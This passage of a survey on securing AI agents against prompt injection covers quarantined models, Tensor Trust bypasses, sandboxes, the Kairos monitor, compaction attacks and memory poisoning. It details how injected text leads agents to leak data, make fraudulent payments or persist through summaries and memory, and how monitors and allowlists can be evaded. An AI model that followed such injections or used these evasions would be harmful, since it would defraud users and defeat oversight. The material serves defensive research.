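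The invoice assistant could use map-reduce to find this month's invoices in a folder. An attacker could get a malicious file marked as an invoice, but they could do the same by writing a fake invoice. The pattern does not help with paying the invoice, because the payment needs details that a yes-or-no answer cannot provide.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can provide reliable safety guarantees while they rely on current language models. They recommend building agents for specific jobs and choosing a design pattern whose restrictions still let the agent do its job. The results for CaMeL and FIDES fit this advice, since both systems lose the most performance on tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads.

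### False answers from a quarantined model

A quarantined model without tools can still do harm if the agent's plan relies on its answer. Dongol considers an assistant that gives such a model both an attacker's email and the user's private notes, then sends its answer as a reply. An injection in the email can make the model quote the notes. The agent makes only the calls in its plan, so it passes the test for unwanted effects, but it still leaks private data. Labels that stop any answer computed from the notes from leaving would prevent the leak, but they would also block the legitimate reply.

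The risk is greater when the answer decides who gets access. Dongol models a support desk that must authenticate customers before it discusses their orders. The plan reads the customer's credential and order details from trusted records, then reads an incoming email. It gives the email and the credential to a quarantined model and asks whether the email contains the credential. If the model answers yes, the plan replies with the order details.

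An attacker who doesn't know the credential can still write an email that makes the model answer yes, and the same email works for every customer. Like the booking assistant, the desk has relative security and relative integrity but lacks relative robustness.

Dongol proves exactly when the support desk is safe. Write $A(e, r)$ if the model accepts email $e$ as containing credential $r$. Relative robustness holds if and only if no email satisfies

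$$A(e, r_1) \;\text{ and }\; A(e, r_2) \quad\text{for valid credentials } r_1 \neq r_2.$$

Testing can't establish that a language model will never accept the same email for two different credentials, because there are too many possible emails. A developer can instead hide the correct credential $r$ from the model and have it only extract whatever credential the email $e$ contains, written $x(e)$. Ordinary code then accepts the email if and only if $x(e) = r$. The code can't accept one email for two different credentials $r_1$ and $r_2$, because that would require $r_1 = x(e) = r_2$. The model may still extract the wrong text, but an attacker now has to supply the right credential to get an email accepted.

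Real models have failed in this way in recorded games of Tensor Trust. Players of this online game protected accounts with prompts that contained a secret access code and told a model to grant access to anyone who gave it. Dongol selected 43 of these defences, which used 36 different codes. Each had accepted its own code and refused a wrong guess, but the same short input, which contained none of the codes, had opened all 43.

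The game's accounts held no private data, so Dongol placed an imaginary secret record behind each one and replayed the models' recorded answers. That one input obtained all 43 records. When ordinary code compared the input with the access code instead, it accepted the right code every time and rejected the injection. Dongol chose these 43 accounts because the attack had worked on them, so the result doesn't measure how often such defences fail. But it shows that a check can pass the obvious tests, accepting a right code and rejecting a wrong one, and still admit anyone who finds wording that gets past it.

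### Adoption by late 2026

On 20 May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release of FIDES, previously a research system, in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. This version is middleware, code that runs between the agent and its tools. It labels content, carries the labels through tool calls and applies policies. Microsoft's documentation gives the confidentiality labels as public, private and user-identity, a simpler scheme than the sets of readers in the research paper.

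Microsoft has also described prototypes based on GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, and on the Model Context Protocol. One of its examples is the GitHub attack described earlier, in which a stranger's issue exposed private code. Labels would keep track of who may read the private code, and a policy could block the agent from posting it publicly while still letting the agent answer the issue.

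For CaMeL, Google has published research code, which Foerster and colleagues used as the basis for their screen-operating agent.

A framework feature may be available without being widely used. Microsoft wrote in its May announcement that most agents in production relied on a defensive system prompt or a hand-written allowlist. The company was promoting an alternative, but its description fits the defaults that the audits of agent frameworks found.

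Developers who adopt labels have to assign them correctly, and they may be tempted to label too much content as trusted because each untrusted label blocks some useful work. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might relabel a document as trusted after a prompt injection classifier finds no injection in it. The agent would then complete more tasks, but an attacker would only need to fool the classifier.

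## What can be enforced on an agent that plans as it goes?

A coding agent fixing a failing test reads the error message, opens a file, tries a change and runs the test again. It chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one, and many of the steps are short programs it has just written. The fence theorem does not apply to such agents because they have no plan fixed in advance. A defender can still limit what the agent does outside its own machine or workspace, whatever the model outputs.

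These limits have to work below the level of tool calls. A check like ScopeGate's can inspect a call that runs the project's tests, but not what the test scripts do once they start. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which its AI red team published in January 2026, therefore recommends enforcing limits in the operating system, which can apply them to every process the agent starts. NVIDIA treats three controls as mandatory: the agent may connect only to approved sites, may not write outside its workspace, and may not change configuration files anywhere. It also recommends keeping secrets such as access tokens away from the agent.

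### Outgoing network traffic

An agent with an open connection can send source code to a stranger's server or give an attacker remote control of the machine. Limiting the agent to a list of approved sites prevents both, except through the sites on the list. The defaults of four coding agents differ widely, according to documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub, and Cursor's *Secrets & Network*.

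| Agent | Outgoing traffic by default | A gap the vendor describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with its sandbox on | No site until the user or a reviewing model allows it | Built-in web tools, hooks and local tool servers run outside the sandbox |
| Codex on a user's machine | None | If the user turns access on without a separate domain filter, commands can connect anywhere |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | GitHub's own hosts, package registries and similar sites | The firewall covers only processes the agent starts from its shell, and sophisticated attacks may bypass it |
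| Cursor cloud agents | Anywhere | Even the strictest setting leaves Cursor's services and code-hosting sites reachable |

An agent limited to a list of allowed sites can still send data to any site on that list. Anthropic warns that data can be stolen through a broad entry such as github.com. Cursor's agents upload screenshots to one Amazon storage address, and Cursor cautions that allowing all the addresses in that region would let the agent reach every storage account there. Claude Code's filter also relies on the hostname a program supplies and by default does not inspect encrypted traffic, so a program may be able to reach a site not on the list.

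The invoice assistant has to reach the bank, so the bank must be on the list of allowed destinations. The network limit stops the assistant from sending the mailbox's contents to an unknown server, but not from paying a thief through the bank.

### Files and settings

By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox and Codex can write only to the project's directories and temporary ones. An injection therefore can't change files elsewhere that run automatically under the user's account, such as a terminal's startup file. NVIDIA recommends that companies also block the most sensitive paths centrally, so that users can't approve access to them.

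Within the workspace, the agent can still delete work or plant a flaw in code that colleagues will run. It can also read far more than it can write, because both products let commands read almost any file on the computer by default, according to OpenAI and Anthropic. Users can add exceptions. For example, OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a profile that hides a project's `.env` files, which often contain access keys.

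Anthropic points out that the file and network limits depend on each other. An agent with unrestricted network access can send out a private key it has read, and an agent that can write files anywhere may alter the system to regain network access.

Configuration files need their own rule because many of them are inside the workspace. Some define hooks, commands that run automatically at certain events, often outside the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox denies writes to these files, and the only way to lift the protection is to turn off file isolation altogether. Codex keeps its own settings and the project's version-control data read-only. NVIDIA would let only the user edit configuration files, directly, and would not let the agent ask for approval to change them.

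This control stops an agent from widening its own permissions, as GitHub Copilot's agent could in CVE-2025-53773. It does not cover ordinary project files that later run with more authority than the agent has. Anthropic gives the example of a script that the user has exempted from the sandbox because it needs a database. If the script is in the project's directory, the agent can edit it, and the edited script then runs with the user's full access.

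All of this depends on the sandbox running. Claude Code ships with the sandbox turned off, and by default it runs commands unsandboxed if a required component is missing. The model may also try to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox, and if a rule already allows that command, it runs without a prompt. Administrators can disable both fallbacks.

### Secrets supplied by a proxy

Like the research systems MiniScope and SUDP, Claude Code can keep a credential out of reach, in this case from sandboxed commands. It masks the credential in three steps:

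1. A sandboxed command sees a placeholder where the access token would be.
2. The command sends a request that contains the placeholder.
3. A proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real token, but only if the request is going to an approved host.

OpenAI recommends a similar broker to developers who build on its agent service. Cursor's "runtime secrets" give less protection because Cursor removes them from the transcript and tool results but loads them as environment variables, which code written by the agent can read.

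Masking prevents theft of the token, but the agent can still do everything the token allows at the approved host. For example, a proxy that holds a bank token will attach it to a request that sends money to a thief's account. The list of approved hosts also needs care. In Claude Code, a masked token without its own host list goes to every site the sandbox is allowed to reach.

### Why a sandbox permits misuse

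Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a reported bug and publish the fix. The agent needs to read the project, connect to the code-hosting site and use a token that can publish there. Following an injected instruction to publish a private file requires the same access. At the operating-system level, both cases appear as a process that reads a permitted file and contacts a permitted site.

Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) observe in *KAIROS* that a sandboxed agent is still a confused deputy. Isolation gives a place to stop an agent's effects, but something else has to decide which ones to stop. They built a runtime monitor to make that decision and published it in October 2026.

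### How Kairos holds an action

Kairos runs an unmodified agent in a microVM and puts a monitor at the microVM's boundary. The monitor observes changes to the project's files, network requests and the text the agent exchanges with its user, but not the model's reasoning or tool calls. A script the agent wrote produces the same kinds of events as a built-in tool, so the agent can't avoid the monitor by writing a program.

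Hempel and colleagues give the example of an agent that is setting up a project from a guide it found online. The guide, which an attacker wrote, tells it to install a hook that runs whenever someone records a new version of the code. Many legitimate projects use such hooks. A monitor that has to decide immediately will either break ordinary setups or let the malicious hook in. Kairos postpones the decision:

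1. The agent writes the hook. Its content comes from an untrusted source, so Kairos saves it in a copy of the project that only the agent sees.
2. The agent continues and records a new version, which runs the hook.
3. The hook tries to send the developer's private key to an outside server, and the policy refuses.
4. A reviewer, called the oracle, sees what the hook did and discards it. The real project never contained it.

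The oracle can be a person or a language model. Kairos can also hold network requests that change something, giving the agent a stand-in reply so it can keep working. It can't postpone requests that fetch information, because the agent needs the answer, so the oracle decides on those before they are sent.

Before the oracle sees anything, Kairos applies a policy written by the operator. Let $G(e)$ be the values that steer an effect $e$, such as a recipient or a command, and $T$ the values the agent has received from trusted sources. Let $\ell(e)$ be the sensitivity of the data in the effect and $c(e)$ the highest level its destination may receive. Then

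$$\text{decision}(e) = \begin{cases} \text{refuse} & \text{if a rule forbids } e, \\ \text{release} & \text{if } G(e) \subseteq T \text{ and } \ell(e) \sqsubseteq c(e), \\ \text{defer to the oracle} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The oracle can't override a refusal. The text of an email summary is allowed to come from an untrusted message because it doesn't control any action, but if the recipient comes from an untrusted message, the oracle decides.

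The account number on Bob's invoice is not in $T$, because the user gave Bob's name but not his account number. Kairos defers the payment, and the oracle must decide whether the request covers this account. If the policy names a supplier register as a trusted source and the agent has read Bob's account number there, the payment needs no review. But Kairos only compares values, so the account number of any other supplier in the register would also pass.

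### What Kairos guarantees and what it assumes

Hempel and colleagues guarantee confinement, which means that every effect goes through the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and nobody outside sees an effect the monitor refuses. This holds even for a fully hostile agent, provided that the microVM has no way out except through the monitor, the host and the monitor work correctly, and the company supplying the model does not help the attacker. The last condition is necessary because the monitor lets all traffic to that company through.

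Hempel and colleagues do not guarantee that the monitor releases only the right effects. Kairos recognises a value by comparing text, ignoring capitalisation and spaces, so an agent that re-encoded a secret could get it past the check. Hempel and colleagues assume that an injected agent follows instructions but doesn't disguise values this way. They also exclude escapes from the microVM, hidden communication channels, and harm done by the agent's answer to its user.

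### Security, task completion and delay

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the oracle, Kairos stopped most attacks without reducing the number of tasks completed.

| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos, refusing all deferred effects | Not measurably different from Kairos | 42.7% | 34.7% |
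| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

The policy alone accounts for the low attack rate. The oracle roughly doubles the number of completed tasks by releasing legitimate effects that the policy can't approve. In runs without attacks, the policy released 83% of effects by itself, and the oracle wrongly refused only one of the rest.

AgentDyn's open-ended tasks are a better test of an agent that plans as it goes. With GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 37.8% undefended to 1.7% with the defence. Without an attack, the defended agent completed 51.7% of tasks, close to the undefended 53.3% and far above Progent's 6.7%. Under attack, its completion rate fell to 37.1%, compared with 55.5% undefended. Hempel and colleagues attribute this loss to held actions that later steps depended on. Tasks that continued past one held action kept 90% of their completion rate, but those that continued past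 two or more kept only 62%.

AutoDojo's adaptive attacker succeeded against Kairos 8.8% of the time, slightly more often than against Progent. The successful attacks were on tasks where the user tells the agent to follow a document, because the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's own. Bob's invoice is close to this case. An attacker who knew how the oracle works might do better.

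None of these attacks ran against the microVM. The benchmarks simulate their tools, so Hempel and colleagues connected the monitor through an adapter that gave it each tool's name and arguments. In a real deployment, the monitor would receive only file operations and requests, which carry less information about what an action means. The benchmarks also contain no attack whose steps each look legitimate, so nobody has measured how well Kairos handles cases like the hook. Hempel and colleagues ran each configuration once.

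When timed, the real boundary added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 to each network request, which is negligible next to a model's response time. Those figures exclude the oracle, whose calls increased token use by 17.7% without attacks and 33.6% under attack.

### The Agent Access Model

Kairos mainly checks where the values in an action came from. *The Agent Access Model*, published by Silverlock in August 2026, proposes making permission depend on what the agent has already read. Under this proposal, a system should judge every action against the agent's identity, the task it was authorised to perform, and the protected resources it has touched so far in the run. The proposal includes no measurements, and Cloudflare, which published it, sells network and computing services that could host such a design.

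A run starts with a ceiling on what it may do. Someone writes a template for each kind of task, and the system intersects the calls $M$ that the template permits with the authority $U$ of the person or system that started the task and the authority $S$ of the agent service. The data's owners can impose further limits. Certain reads, which the policy lists in advance, then remove a set of calls $R$:

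$$C_0 = M \cap U \cap S, \qquad C_{k+1} = C_k \setminus R \subseteq C_k.$$

Silverlock calls this the Trust Ratchet, because permissions can only shrink during a run and neither the model nor a person can restore them. Work that needs a removed permission has to start as a newly authorised task in a fresh environment, much as with Dongol's session fence.

### A support call before and after a read

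Silverlock illustrates this with a finance agent that runs every night. It fetches a settlement report from a payment processor, compares it with two of the company's ledgers, and posts a summary to the finance team. It may also open a support case with the processor if something goes wrong.

| Call | Before the agent reads the report | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the processor's report | Allowed | Refused |
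| Open a support case | Allowed | Refused |
| Read the two ledgers | Allowed | Allowed |
| Post the summary to the finance channel | Allowed | Allowed |

When the report arrives, the harness keeps it out of the model's context until every part of the system that enforces permissions has confirmed the new limits. The agent then reads the ledgers, and a memo in one of them contains an injected instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The model attempts the call, which the agent's permissions allowed before it read the report, but the harness now blocks it. If the agent tries to connect directly instead, the network controls block that separately.

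The agent can still post its summary, which is limited to a status and some totals, with no free text. An injection therefore couldn't put the account history in the summary, but it might make the agent report that the ledgers match when they don't.

The report is untrusted because another company wrote it, but the ratchet reacts because the policy lists the report as protected. Silverlock is mainly meant to prevent data theft. If an agent reads a malicious web page that the policy doesn't list, it keeps all its permissions. An operator could list the first read of any outside email in the policy and remove the payment tool at that point, but then the invoice assistant couldn't pay Bob, just as it couldn't with a fence.

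Silverlock acknowledges that broad restrictions will block legitimate work. He suggests using records of refused calls to improve the templates for later runs, and having a person approve each change because an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine. He doesn't claim to have solved the problem of one agent serving two users with different permissions.

### How this compares with a fixed plan

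CaMeL and, where its conditions hold, the fence theorem tie an agent's calls to a plan made from the user's request, so an assistant whose plan contains one payment never makes two. Without a plan, a defender can guarantee only outer limits. A sandbox can prevent commands from writing outside the workspace, Kairos can ensure that nothing leaves without a decision, and the Trust Ratchet can keep a removed permission from returning during the run. These guarantees need no trusted planner, and they hold even when an agent misbehaves for reasons other than an injection, including its own mistakes. But they treat all actions inside the limits alike. Whether a permitted action is one the user wanted depends on the policy and the oracle. For Kairos, the evidence on that is a measured attack rate, which a more skilled attacker could raise.

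Fixed plans are not always an option. Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out of their AgentDyn comparison because CaMeL fixes its program before the task begins, and AgentDyn's tasks require the agent to keep planning as it learns more.

A list of allowed payees and a maximum amount protect the invoice assistant equally well with or without a plan. A limit of one payment per request is weaker than a plan with one payment, because an injected payment to a listed supplier could use up that limit before the assistant pays Bob.

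## How does untrusted content reach later turns and later sessions?

A fresh session gives the invoice assistant an empty context, so the model no longer reads Bob's email. But the assistant may have saved a note about Bob's account number or edited a project file during the old session, and the harness may load either one later. Content from the email can also reach later turns of a long conversation, because harnesses replace earlier turns with a summary. The note, file or summary can repeat the email's words without recording who wrote them.

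### Four carriers

| Carrier | When the model reads it again | Why nobody can tell who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of earlier turns | Later in the same session | A model merges the user's words, documents and tool results into one text |
| Memory store | In any session that loads or retrieves the entry | The agent saves an outsider's claim in its own words |
| Project instruction file | At the start of the next session | The harness presents the file as a user message, whoever edited it last |
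| Saved transcript | When the session resumes | The harness believes the author marked beside each record, which an agent with file access may be able to change |

Claude Code inserts a project's `CLAUDE.md` file into a user message at the start of a session. If an injection leads the agent to add a sentence to that file, the next session receives the sentence as if the user had written it. This risk is different from an agent editing its permission settings, because the instruction file grants no permissions.

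In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) tested whether a saved transcript could carry untrusted content in Codex. They edited the summary in a session file to include a false statement that the user was waiting for a payment. Guardian, the model that reviews Codex's actions, then approved the attacker's payment in 5 of 33 trials. The authorization boundary failed because Guardian treated the summary as evidence of what the user wanted. On 15 October 2026, OpenAI changed Guardian to attribute summaries to the assistant, and the new version approved the payment in none of the 33 trials.

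### How compaction changes a policy

Compaction replaces earlier turns with a model-written summary when a conversation approaches the model's context limit. Fei and colleagues recorded 100 automatic compactions in Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex. In all of them, the harness inserted the summary as the latest user message in the conversation.

This matters for systems such as Progent, which derive a policy from the user's request. Progent reads the request from the position of the latest user message, which Fei and colleagues call the request slot. In one of their banking examples, the policy changes like this:

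1. The user asks how much they spent in March. Progent's policy allows no transfers.
2. The agent reads a transaction record that contains an injected payment instruction and attempts the payment. Progent refuses it.
3. The session reaches its limit, and the summary lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work.
4. Progent derives a new policy from the summary. It allows one transfer, to the attacker's account.

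Progent correctly enforces the new policy, which grants only what the text in the slot calls for. But the user never wrote that text.

The published version of Progent derives its initial policy once per session, so a later summary can't affect that derivation. Fei and colleagues changed Progent to derive a new policy for each request, because a policy fixed at the first request fits later requests badly. In 60 sessions with two tasks and no attack, the agent completed the second task in 7 sessions (12%) with a fixed policy and in 41 (68%) with a new policy for each request. The weakness they found is therefore in their modified version, though the reviewing models in current products also judge actions against the user's messages.

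Whether the attacker's account ended up in the policy depended on where the harness put the summary. When GPT-4o-mini's summary was in the request slot, 16 of 30 policies listed the account. When the harness presented the same summaries as tool results, none of 28 did. Injections that Progent had blocked before compaction succeeded afterwards in 31 of 100 cases, compared with 33 for an agent with no defence.

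This kind of mistake can happen without an attacker. Fei and colleagues cite a Codex user who reported that a summary described the assistant's own plan as something the user had authorized.

### When the user has already named the payee

A policy should be safest when the user has stated which account to pay. To test this, Fei and colleagues had the user give the landlord's account number and ask what a notice said. The attacker's notice contained a different account number, written as plain data with no instruction to the agent. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 compacted the conversation into summaries, using the compaction prompts from Claude Code and Codex. The user then asked to pay this month's rent.

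| Model that wrote the policy | Policies from the summary that admit the notice's account | Policies from the user's own words that admit it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 290 of 320 (91%) | 0 of 80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 189 of 320 (59%) | 0 of 80 |

The summary listed the account from the notice next to the one the user gave, and the policy writer often accepted both. GPT-5.4-mini, acting as the agent, then paid the account from the notice in 33 of 80 episodes.

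The summaries handled injected instructions much better. When the notice told the agent to pay the attacker, every summary that retained the attacker's account marked it as suspicious, and no rent policy allowed payments to it. The same contrast appeared in live Claude Code sessions. When the notice contained a payment instruction, the summary typically described it as declined, and the policy left the account out. When the notice only listed a rent account, the resulting policy allowed a redirected payment in four of five sessions.

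The compaction prompt also affects the risk. Across 18 prompts from 11 harnesses, the share of banking summaries that kept the attacker's account ranged from 8% to 85%. How the summaries described the transfer mattered too. Gemini CLI's summaries described it as blocked, and 3 of the 20 that kept the account led to a policy that listed it. Summaries from OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, described the transfer as pending work, and 9 of the 11 that kept the account led to a policy that listed it.

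### The retention bound

A policy can list the attacker's account only if the account reaches the model that writes the policy. Suppose a policy has at most $\ell$ characters, and the account number is so unpredictable that even the best guess is right with probability at most $2^{-h}$. If neither the summary nor the tool descriptions reveal anything about the number, Fei and colleagues prove that

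$$\Pr[\text{the policy contains the account}] \le \ell^2\, 2^{-h}.$$

A text of $\ell$ characters contains at most $\ell^2$ different strings, and each is one guess. A policy of 1,000 characters therefore contains at most a million guesses. The probability that one of them matches a random 16-digit account number is at most $10^6 \times 10^{-16} = 10^{-10}$.

The measurements agree with this retention bound. In a sample of 1,472 summaries, 918 omitted the attacker's identifier, and none of the policies derived from those 918 contained it.

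But a policy can allow a payment without listing the account, by leaving the recipient open. This happened in 78 of 410 banking cases where the summary had dropped the account. Fei and colleagues ran the agent in 80 episodes with such policies, and it completed the attacker's action in 26, each time after finding the account by rereading the poisoned item. A compaction prompt that hides account numbers is therefore not a sufficient defence.

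### The text-only bound

A better compactor might flag the attacker's data as well as the attacker's instructions. Fei and colleagues prove a limit on this for any text-only system, meaning one that has only the text itself as evidence of who wrote each part of its input. A compactor followed by a policy writer is such a system.

Let $p_L$ be the probability that the system admits the account in a genuine record, and $p_A$ the probability that it admits the account in a forged one. Let $P_L$ and $P_A$ be the distributions of everything the system reads in the two cases. Then

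$$p_L - p_A \le \mathrm{TV}(P_L, P_A).$$

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if genuine and forged records look exactly alike, and 1 if the text is always enough to identify a forgery.

For example, suppose 90% of genuine rent notices contain a tenancy reference, 70% of forged ones do, and nothing else distinguishes them. The distance is 0.2. A system that accepts 90% of the genuine notices must accept at least 70% of the forged ones. If forgers include the reference as often as landlords do, the distance falls to zero, and the system accepts both kinds equally often.

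This explains why compactors flagged instructions but rarely data. An injected instruction stands out because there is no reason for a genuine notice to contain instructions for an AI agent, but a forged account number looks like any other. A stronger model or a better prompt can bring a system closer to the bound but not past it, because the system still has to judge from the text.

### The witnessed-request gate

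Fei and colleagues respond by giving the agent and the policy writer different inputs. The agent still reads the summary, while the policy writer receives only the user's own messages. Their witnessed-request gate delivers those messages in three steps:

1. **Authentication on arrival.** When the user sends message $x_i$, the harness computes a tag, called a witness, with a secret key $K$ that the agent can't access:
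$$w_i = \mathrm{MAC}_K(\text{session}, i, \text{origin}, x_i).$$
A MAC, or message authentication code, is a short value that only a holder of the key can produce. Any change to the text, its position $i$ or its origin makes the tag invalid.
2. **Verbatim carrying.** At compaction, a trusted program copies the witnessed messages without changing a character. It also computes a second tag over the complete list, the session, the number of this compaction and the number of messages.
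3. **Checks before use.** The gate verifies both kinds of tag. It also confirms that the messages are numbered $1, \dots, m$ in order and that $m$ matches the harness's current count. If a check fails, the policy is empty and permits no calls.

The witnesses prevent a forged record from passing as a user message. The tag over the ordered list prevents an attacker who can write to a saved transcript from replaying an old payment request in place of a newer message. The count prevents that attacker from leaving out the user's latest message, such as "cancel that payment".

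Fei and colleagues prove that, if these components work correctly and the keys stay secret, the policy writer receives either all the user's messages in order or nothing. An attacker can make the gate block the agent's work but can't add text to the policy writer's input. They then ran 40 attacked episodes from AgentDojo:

| Source of the policy | What the agent reads | Policies that list the attacker | Attacks completed | Tasks completed |
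|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary as a user message | 18 | 7 | 9 |
| The user's follow-up message only | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Gate | Summary as a user message | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Gate | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Gate | The user's messages only | 0 | 1 | 26 |
| Request, without compaction | Full transcript | 1 | 2 | 27 |

With the gate, no attack succeeded while the agent read the summary. One attack succeeded when the agent read only the user's messages, but it had also succeeded without compaction. Zero successes in forty episodes would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

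Moving the summary into a tool result worked almost as well as the gate in these episodes, but it also removes the user's earlier messages from the policy writer's input. In the rent test, the follow-up message contained no account, and every policy derived from it alone left the recipient open. Under the gate's policies, the agent attempted 34 payments to the notice's account, and the policies blocked all of them.

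The gate also resisted eight kinds of attack on its records, each tried on 76 transcripts. A simpler filter modelled on Codex's, which accepts every user message not marked as a summary, gave the policy writer the same text as the gate in all 40 episodes. However, the filter accepted replayed messages when the records passed through a file the agent could write to. If the harness keeps the user's messages somewhere the agent can't write to, that store can replace the tags. The gate's checks take less than half a millisecond per request. Fei and colleagues tested the gate on replayed sessions and have not yet built it into a product.

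### Values the user leaves to a document

The gate works for the rent payment because the user stated the landlord's account. It does not solve the earlier example of Bob's invoice, where the account number is only in the email. When the summary was a tool result, 6 of the gate's 40 policies still allowed the attacker's call because the user's request did not specify the recipient.

The text-only bound applies again. The witnesses prove that the user wrote the request, but they are identical whether Bob or a thief wrote the invoice. A system can do better only if it authenticates the document's source, for example by checking the supplier's signature on an invoice. Trusting the tool that fetches the document is not enough, because even a completely reliable mail tool can return a stranger's words. Fei and colleagues therefore decide field by field which tool outputs get a witness.

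Text that the user pastes into a message counts as the user's own, so a user who copies a forged notice into the chat gives it a valid witness.

### How agents save text to long-term memory

Memory can carry an outsider's text into sessions weeks later. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways in which an agent comes to write it:

- Text in the context tells the agent to remember something.
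- The system prompt has a standing rule to save useful information, and the model decides what qualifies.
- The harness compacts the conversation and saves the result to persistent memory.
- The agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure, often called a skill.

They trace the risk to nine weaknesses in models, prompts and system design. For example, rules about what to save are often vague, and usually nothing checks an entry after the model decides to save it and before it is stored.

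Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 test cases. In each, an agent does an ordinary task that involves planted text. The researchers then check the agent's memory for the planted instruction. If it is there, they start a new session with a related request. They tested two agents, OpenClaw and Nous Research's HERMES, both running on the model GPT-OSS-120B. In the table, "Used" is the share of saved entries that influenced the later session.

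| Planted text | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: used | HERMES: saved | HERMES: used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A direct command to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| A command that takes effect when the user next agrees to something | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| A claim repeated until compaction treats it as important | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| A false fact that reads like routine information | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
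| A false record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| A harmful step in a task that becomes a skill | – | – | 58.3% | 61.7% |

Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all cases in which planted text affected a later session. For the command that waits for the user's agreement, this is about 9% on OpenClaw and 70% on HERMES. HERMES saves to memory more freely and puts its memory into the system prompt of every new session. In the tested version of OpenClaw, the agent had to search its memory for an entry. But OpenClaw's `MEMORY.md` notes load into every session, so this difference may not apply to everything OpenClaw saves.

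PromptArmor, the best of the prompt injection detectors tested, flagged 84% of the planted attacks that contained recognisable commands but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or experiences.

Dash and colleagues used only one model. In some domains, including email, they gave the agent the planted text in a block labelled as external data instead of through a tool. The success rates could be quite different with other models or real tools.

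### How a poisoned memory spreads

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, compared five memory systems over longer periods. Each agent did a series of tasks in separate sessions with a shared memory. If $M_{t-1}$ is the memory before session $t$ and $\tau_t$ is the record of that session, the memory afterwards is

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t),$$

where $U$ stands for whatever the system does to extract, merge or link information. The researchers planted text once, in a tool result in the first session. When the agent later retrieved the poisoned entry and acted on it, the record of that session could produce new poisoned entries.

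In 15% to 46% of runs with GPT-5.6 Luna, depending on the memory system, the planted text led to the attacker's goal in at least one later session. After the researchers optimised the text for each system, the range was 30% to 71%.

With the optimised text, 37% to 63% of the sessions that retrieved poisoned memory retrieved entries written or altered after the original attack. In those sessions, deleting only the original entry would have left poisoned entries behind. The model may also treat several entries that agree as an established practice.

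Memory was harder to poison when it already held other material. When Yang and colleagues first loaded about 50 harmless conversations into memory, the attacker's goal appeared in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and in none with a system called Letta. With another system, Memora, the goal still appeared at least once in 45% of runs.

### Binding each memory to its origin

The obvious remedy is to store each memory with a label recording its source. Qu and colleagues likewise argue that marks on sensitive data must persist across sessions. In their example, one user discusses a private budget with an agent, which later reveals it to another user.

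A label helps only if an attacker can't remove it. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three ways to remove it, which it calls laundering. The agent may paraphrase a web page into a note that looks like its own. A trusted tool may repeat the attacker's text in its output. Or the attacker may plant the same claim in several places so that the sources seem to confirm each other.

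Louck's system, TMA-NM, labels each item when the agent saves it. The label is based on the channel the text arrived through, never on the text itself. As in FIDES, anything derived from an untrusted item stays untrusted.

Suppose the assistant saved Bob's account number from an email in a note last month, and the user now asks it to pay Bob. The number is still untrusted, no matter how the note is worded. TMA-NM allows the payment only if the user approves this exact payment or if two independent trusted sources, such as the company's supplier register and the bank, confirm the account.

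Across eight models, direct memory attacks succeeded 84% of the time against an undefended agent, and laundered attacks succeeded 68% of the time. A defence that judges content stopped the direct attacks but still let through 68% of the laundered ones, while a defence that tracks which memory entries were derived from which others let through 47%. TMA-NM stopped both kinds and allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources confirmed. With Mem0, a memory system in commercial use, the attack success rate fell from 50% to zero in 96 trials.

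Louck built his own versions of the competing defences. His stand-in for CaMeL and FIDES treats memory as clean, so its failure is weak evidence about a version that saves labels with the data. An exhaustive check of a small model of TMA-NM, with three memory items and up to two sessions, found no violation. Louck extends this result to larger systems partly through an argument worked out by hand.

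The guarantee depends on correct labels and independent sources. When Louck simulated an attacker who controlled two trusted sources, 67% of attacks succeeded under the two-source rule. TMA-NM restricts only actions, so a poisoned memory can still distort an answer the user relies on. Louck has not measured how often two trusted sources are available in practice, which affects how often the user has to confirm a payment.

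TMA-NM's origin labels limit what a saved note can authorize, but they don't show that a genuine user message is old or that a later one is missing. The witnessed-request gate detects both through its ordering and count.

### What a reset must clear

Dongol's session fence restores an agent's tools once nothing from untrusted content remains within the model's reach. Deleting the conversation is only part of this. Before the payment tool returns, the system also has to clear or quarantine:

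- summaries of the old session, and any saved transcript that the harness could resume;
- memory entries and skills that the agent wrote or changed after its first untrusted read;
- instruction files and other automatically loaded files that it edited after that point;
- policies and standing approvals that rest on any of this text.

Everything the agent writes after its first untrusted read has to count as untrusted, as in FIDES. Searching for the attacker's wording would miss paraphrases and the copies that Yang and colleagues observed.

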